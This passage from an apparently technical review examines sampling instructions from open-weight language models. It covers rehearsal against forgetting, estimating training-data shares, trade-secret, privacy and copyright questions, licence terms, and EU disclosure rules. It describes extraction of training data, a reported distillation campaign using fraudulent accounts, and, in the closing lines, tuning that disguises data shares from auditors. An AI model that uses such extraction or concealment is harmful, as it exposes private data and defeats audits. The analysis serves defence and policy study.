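| Maths and the model's own samples, 1:1 | 27.38 | 26.00 |
| Maths and half as many of its own samples | 28.24 | 29.34 |

The model's own samples preserved more general ability than the real data and interfered less with learning maths. Bansal and Sanghavi compare the real data with the last row, which shows the best-performing amount of samples they tried, but the samples also do better when the amounts are equal. They suggest that real pretraining data are noisier.

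Nearly nine tenths of the last row's advantage over the real data comes from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the scores were 23.19 and 10.69. On the other three general benchmarks, the difference was less than one point. The experiment also tested pretraining data in one small model, so it doesn't show that sampled instructions would beat a developer's real instruction-tuning set.

Their other experiment is closer to Ding and Wang's, but it includes medical scores and a medical-only run, which Ding and Wang's lacks. They tuned R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that reasons before answering, on 32,000 medical examples. Its average on three medical tests rose from 41.60 to 48.13, but its score on AIME, a maths competition, fell from 45.00 to 35.83. Adding the model's own samples raised these scores to 52.48 and 51.67. Most of the loss on GPQA Diamond, a science test, remained. The samples again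 came from the begin token, so this method helped without recovering any user instructions.

Marek and colleagues tested whether rehearsal text has to come from the model itself. They taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a hardware description language, and rehearsed with either its own samples or pretraining data from Olmo 3, a different model. In one set of runs, they penalised changes in the model's predictions at every position in these texts. This almost eliminated forgetting on three knowledge tests, and the two kinds of text worked equally well. But ordinary next-token training on the Olmo 3 data caused more forgetting than no rehearsal did.

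Both methods used the same texts from Olmo 3's data, but next-token training teaches the model to reproduce them, while the KL penalty teaches it to keep its earlier predictions on them. Another developer's data were good enough as long as the model's own earlier predictions were the target, which is hard to explain if rehearsal works only with data resembling the original.

### Which instructions to rehearse

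The KL penalty mainly preserves behaviour in the contexts it covers, so some samples are more useful than others. Sampling from a begin token often produces an article or a program, so few of those samples may show how the model answers users. Shi and colleagues compared such samples with chats, using 9,600 prompts from a public collection, divided equally among instruction following, academic tasks, maths, code and translation. The table shows the average loss on five general benchmarks across their six combinations of model and subject.

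| Text in the rehearsal data | Training target | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.1 |
| The model's samples from the begin token | Its full predictions | 9.2 |
| Public prompts with the model's own answers | Its full predictions | 2.4 |
| Public prompts with the model's own answers | The answers' tokens | 3.1 |
| Public prompts with the dataset's answers | The answers' tokens | 7.5 |

For the same prompts and the same kind of target, replacing the dataset's answers with the model's own reduced the loss from 7.5 to 3.1 points. Using chat answers instead of begin-token samples reduced it from 9.2 to 2.4. Shi and colleagues didn't try to match the prompts to those the developers had used, so low forgetting doesn't require a recovered training mixture. However, the five kinds of prompt overlap with the benchmarks, and all three models have about 4 billion parameters or fewer. Abilities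 the prompts didn't cover, such as refusing harmful requests, may have been less protected.

Sampling from the user marker may therefore be useful for rehearsal even if the samples differ from the original data, because training on the resulting chats can help preserve the model's usual behaviour. Shi and colleagues did not try instructions sampled this way. If the KL explanation is right, the best mix of instructions depends on what people will use the model for, which may differ from both the training mixture α and the generation mixture π. A hospital that needs its model to write code could include more coding instructions than either mixture contains.

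### Combining real and generated data

When the original data are public, developers can train on both those data and the model's own outputs. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes a version of NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super with added training in Welsh, British culture and computer-terminal tasks. The roughly 116,000 training examples included 15,000 from Nemotron's original post-training data, 8,200 of Nemotron's own answers to prompts from the public UltraChat dataset, and about 2,000 reasoning texts it generated.

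After training, Jupiter-N improved on two small Welsh tests and solved 52.7 percent of terminal tasks, up from 43.6 percent. Its GSM8K score rose from 93.56 to 94.01. Drayson credits the rehearsal data with preventing forgetting, but reports no results for a 120B model trained without that data. Jupiter-N was also trained with LoRA, which restricts changes to the model's weights and can reduce forgetting by itself.

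Trial runs on a 4B version of Nemotron give mixed support. Training on the new data without generated rehearsal lowered the IFEval score from 88.7 to 86.1 percent, and adding the rehearsal brought it back to 88.2. The remaining gap was one reason for adding original data to the final mix. The school maths score fell from 85.8 to 81.7 percent without rehearsal and was 81.1 percent with it. Drayson also changed other training settings between runs and warns against treating them as controlled comparisons. The report doesn't compare real and generated data separately, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

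### An experiment that could separate the explanations

OLMo 2 would be a suitable model for such a test. Researchers could fine-tune several copies on the same medical data, each with a different rehearsal set of the same size:

- original instructions with their original responses
- original instructions with OLMo 2's own responses
- instructions sampled after the user marker, with OLMo 2's own responses
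- instructions from an unrelated public dataset, with OLMo 2's own responses

If resemblance to the original data matters most, the original pairs should work best, and the sampled instructions should beat the unrelated ones. If keeping the model close to its starting point matters most, OLMo 2's own responses should beat the original responses to the same instructions, and the source of the instructions should matter less. In one version of the test, the last three sets would need the same balance of tasks. Otherwise, an unrelated dataset could do badly simply because it contains too little maths to preserve the model's maths ability.

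Another version could vary only the proportions of the sampled instructions, using the true training mixture in one run and the model's generation mixture in another. A copy trained on medical data alone would show how much the model forgets without the sampled instructions, and medical scores would show whether each copy had learned the new subject. Repeating each run several times would help distinguish real differences from chance.

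All copies should start from the checkpoint saved right after instruction tuning. The finished model's own responses may preserve improvements from later stages, which would bias the comparison against the original data.

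## What the difference means for trade secrets, privacy and outside audits

A developer can lose an advantage if a rival learns what kinds of tasks it trained its model on, even if the rival never sees any of the examples. If someone's message to a chatbot ended up in the training data, the danger to them is that the message itself will be exposed, and the share of similar messages in the data hardly matters. Auditors mostly want to know how much of the training data each kind of task makes up.

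### The recipe as a trade secret

A rival who knew that a successful model's instruction data were 50 percent maths, 30 percent coding and 20 percent letters could write new examples in those proportions and skip much of the trial and error. Luo and colleagues admit that their method for estimating pretraining shares could be used to "reverse-engineer proprietary dataset curation strategies". It could also help attackers find a model's weaknesses by showing which subjects its training data lacked.

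US law protects some information of this kind as trade secrets. In *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, the lawyer Tishler (2026) explains that a trade secret must have economic value because other people don't know it and can't readily find it out, and that its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. An unpublished recipe could qualify, but the law also lets people take apart a product on public sale to learn how it works.

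Tishler writes about closed models, whose owners can argue that they sold access to the answers but deliberately withheld the model. That argument is much weaker against sampling from the user marker, because this method needs weights that the developer chose to distribute.

Tishler found no published decision directly on distillation as of May 2026. The closest precedent in the article is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which the defendants' bot collected more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. No single quote was a secret, but the appeals court held that taking so many by machine could still be improper. Sampling a million instructions from a model might likewise be improper even if no single instruction is a secret. However, the quotes came directly from Compulife's database, while many sampled instructions may be new text. The court also relied on how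 much access the website's owner had implicitly allowed. A person running downloaded weights on their own computer faces no such limit unless the licence sets one.

### Does distillation pass on the original data?

If a model repeats some of its training examples, anyone who trains another model on its outputs is partly training on those examples. Barbero and colleagues therefore describe distillation as indirect training on the original dataset, and conclude that some of the advantage an open model gets from its data is at risk.

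The logic is sound, but the size of the effect depends on how often the model copies training text, and they give no overall rate. It also depends on who writes the questions. In their experiments, OLMo 2 wrote both the questions and the answers. In ordinary distillation, the rival supplies the questions, so the developer's own prompts are less likely to appear. The answers could still repeat training text, though Li and colleagues found no exact copies among the responses they checked.

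Karim (2026) argues the opposite in *Stealing the mind of a machine*. Distillation copies no files, source code or weights, and the new model only learns patterns from the old model's outputs. Karim compares this to a student who attends a professor's public lectures and later builds a course from the notes. Copyright protects human expression, and a US court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a copyrighted work needs a human author. If a model's outputs therefore have no copyright, training on them does not infringe copyright, at least under traditional doctrine.

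This is a good argument about freshly generated text, but it doesn't cover a question that a person wrote and a model reproduced, because the author keeps their rights when a model repeats their text. Karim's statement that distillation "copies behaviour, not text" is too general, since OLMo 2 wrote out the garbled saree question word for word.

A copied example does not necessarily infringe copyright, though. A short maths question may contain too little original expression to qualify for copyright, and any copyright may belong to a volunteer or a textbook publisher instead of the developer. Some training examples have no human author. Tülu 3's developers, for instance, had GPT-4o write maths problems to suit imaginary people. By Karim's reasoning, nobody would hold copyright in those problems, so another model could repeat them exactly without infringing it.

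News publishers' lawsuits against AI companies involve a similar distinction between text and content. According to Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts*, experts think the publishers must show either that chatbots use their prose, rather than facts, which nobody can copyright, or that AI is diluting the market for human journalism. A newspaper would need particular passages to show that a chatbot uses its prose, and an estimate that 8 percent of the training data was news would not be enough.

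The best-known disputes over distillation concern abilities and access, so they don't depend on whether any training example leaked. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", but objects that these companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. In *Musk v. Altman*, a case about a charitable trust, Elon Musk testified that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

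### What licences say about outputs

Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* sets out two rules for Llama, depending on the version. The Apache Software Foundation's *Generative tooling terms reviewed*, a draft from August 2026, covers many other models. The foundation, which oversees open-source software projects, wanted to know whether contributors could use generated code.

| Downloadable model | Terms for training another model on its outputs |
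|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 | Restricted |
| Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 | Allowed, but the name of a distributed model must begin with "Llama" |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Non-commercial licence; a distributed model's documentation must credit Qwen |
| DeepSeek-V3, original version | Limits on permitted uses extend to the outputs |
| Gemma 4, Qwen3.8-27B | Standard Apache 2.0 licence, which does not mention outputs |

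Xu's and Ding's teams both sampled Llama 3, so the stricter Llama rule applies to their data. Meta describes the rule as a restriction on training "another AI model". That seems to cover the Qwen models that Xu's team trained on Llama 3's samples, unless Meta gave permission, as it may sometimes do for researchers who ask. It is less clear whether the rule covers Ding and Wang's experiment, which trained Llama 3 on its own instructions.

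The newer rule visibly affects model names. The full name of Magpie-Align's *MagpieLM-8B-Chat-v0.1* starts with "Llama3.1", although it would have needed the name whatever data the developers used, because they also built it on a Llama 3.1 base model.

Meta's rule about training on outputs applies whether the outputs are copies of its private data or new text, so Meta can enforce it without showing that a sample matches that data. But the rule doesn't protect the recipe from someone who samples a million instructions, counts the categories and publishes only the percentages, because that person has not trained a model.

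Closed services rely on contracts with their users. Tishler reports that OpenAI's terms forbid using outputs to develop "imitation frontier AI models" and that Anthropic's contain similar restrictions. It is unclear whether breaking such terms turns lawful study of a product into trade secret theft. It is also unclear what happens to a startup that innocently builds on an open model that someone else distilled in breach of the terms. Under US trade secret law, much depends on whether the startup "knew or had reason to know". Someone who downloads a public dataset of sampled instructions could be in a similar position.

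### People whose words are in the data

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her divorce, and the company later trains on the conversation. It does her no harm if an outsider learns that 4 percent of the training data was legal advice, but it could harm her greatly if the model writes out her message with her husband's name in it.

Protecting her also requires a different definition of copying from the developer's. Barbero and colleagues' count includes new equations in a familiar layout, which reveal nothing private about anyone. If the model reworded the woman's message but kept the names and the reason for the divorce, a string comparison might score it as a poor match, even though the output revealed everything private in the message. A privacy test should therefore look for names, dates and unusual combinations of facts as well as measure overall similarity.

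Her message is also a prompt, and masking prompts during training doesn't make them safe. In the hospital-report experiment by Szep and colleagues, models could reproduce some names that had appeared only in the input.

Category shares can be sensitive when the dataset is small or has a confidential purpose. Suppose a bank tunes a model on 2,000 questions about a company it secretly plans to buy. If a third of the instructions sampled from the model are about that company, the plan has leaked, even if none of them appears in the training data. Differential privacy would not prevent this, because it hides the effect of single examples, and all 2,000 are about the company.

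In a very small dataset, a share can even reveal a fact about one person. Suppose a clinic trains a model on conversations with 20 patients, two of whom have HIV, and retrains it after one more patient joins. The share of patients with HIV rises from 10 to 14.3 percent if the new patient has HIV, and falls to 9.5 percent otherwise. An outsider who knew when the patient joined could work out whether the patient has HIV by distinguishing 14.3 percent from 9.5 percent. In experiments on much larger medical datasets, Huang and colleagues' better estimates were off by one to three points, though others were off by far more. Differential privacy would help because the outsider is trying to detect the effect of adding one person.

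### What auditors can learn from shares

Someone checking whether a model was trained on enough Welsh, or too much toxic text, needs to know about the dataset as a whole. Luo and colleagues compare tests for single documents to detecting a grain of sand, which doesn't show what the beach looks like. They suggest that estimates of each category's share of the data could help reviewers decide which versions of a model to examine first, alongside tests of the model's outputs. An estimate that is a few percentage points too high can still be useful for this purpose, provided it rises when the true share rises.

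They defend the method as working "at the distributional level rather than extracting individual training examples". That describes the result, but the auditor first has to collect thousands of generated texts, as with Ding and Wang's method, and some of those texts may be copies of training examples. Publishing the percentages and keeping the texts private gives better protection than the method alone.

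Luo and colleagues list copyright among the possible uses of estimated shares. But an estimate that 12 percent of the data came from books doesn't show whether a particular author's book was included, which is the evidence that author would need for a complaint. The method also assumes that the auditor's list of categories is complete, so it cannot discover a kind of data missing from the list.

### What the EU requires developers to publish

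Auditors would have less need to estimate the shares if developers disclosed them. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

The summary must cover every stage of training, and the notice explicitly includes "model alignment and fine-tuning". Instruction-tuning data therefore fall within the rule, but they have no section of their own. The developer has to spread them over several sections according to where they came from:

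- For data written by another AI model, the developer names that model if it is on the market.
- For data that it paid people to label, the developer describes the source in a few sentences.
- For data from users' conversations, the developer states that it used them and which products they came from. Customers' data for tuning a model to a specific purpose are exempt from this section, which would keep the bank's questions out of it.
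- For public datasets, the developer names only the large ones.

A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3 percent of all the public data of its type that the developer used. If a developer used 5 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 150 billion tokens, more than a hundred times the size of OLMo 2's entire instruction-tuning set. Smaller datasets need only a general description.

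Developers don't have to report shares in the template. The Commission says the template "does not require disclosure of the exact mix and composition of data ...", because it wanted to protect confidential information about how providers curate their data. Developers report only the total size of each type of data, within very broad ranges. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A developer could complete the template in full without revealing whether maths made up 5 or 50 percent of its instruction data.

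Many summaries fall short even of this. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin searches for them and grades their transparency and usefulness. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* counts 80 summaries and lists another 46 models that seem to need one but for which the lab found none. Apertus, an open-data model, received an A and an A+, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models as old as Llama 3 have until August 2027.

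The AI Office will not check whether a developer used particular works. However, the Office or an outside researcher could use estimates from samples to roughly check a summary's general claims. If a summary mentioned no medical data but a tenth of the sampled instructions were about patients, they would have reason to ask the developer about it. The mismatch would not prove that the summary was false, since the model could have learned to write such instructions from the web.

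### What developers can do

Removing duplicates is the obvious first step, and Barbero and colleagues cite Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel's 2022 paper *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*. Barbero and colleagues found that their samples came closest to training examples that had many versions or resembled data from earlier stages. These results suggest that a developer should search across all stages of training and look for reworded versions as well as exact copies. Deduplication does less to protect an unusual message that occurs only once, which a model can also memorise. It may change the category shares, but outsiders can estimate the new shares just as well as the old ones.

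Leaving sensitive examples out is more reliable, but the experiment by Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues showed that leaving out one text makes little difference if the data contain others almost like it. A developer who wants to keep a fact out of a model therefore has to find every text that contains it. If the developer leaves out a whole category, though, an outsider may notice the gap and guess that the model is weak there.

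Developers can run the extraction test on a model before releasing it, because they have the training data that outsiders lack and sampling a million instructions costs little. Barbero and colleagues found that string matching on whole examples can miss an exactly copied question, so developers should also compare the questions alone and use embeddings to find reworded copies. Examples set aside before training would provide a baseline.

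A clean result would not prove that the model is safe to release. A prompt that the model writes once in a million attempts has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in 100,000 test samples, but is almost certain to appear if outsiders later draw ten million samples. The developer can reduce this risk by calculating the probability of each training prompt directly, as Barbero and colleagues did for Open-Reasoner-Zero's questions. They note that this measures only the exact text, so a model could give a question a low probability and still have learned its style. Once the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw them or make people use a filter.

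None of these steps hides the mix of tasks in the tuning data. But extra preference tuning can disguise the share of a group in the data, as Huang and colleagues showed with patients' gender. A developer who did the same for task categories would also mislead any auditor who relied on the model's outputs.
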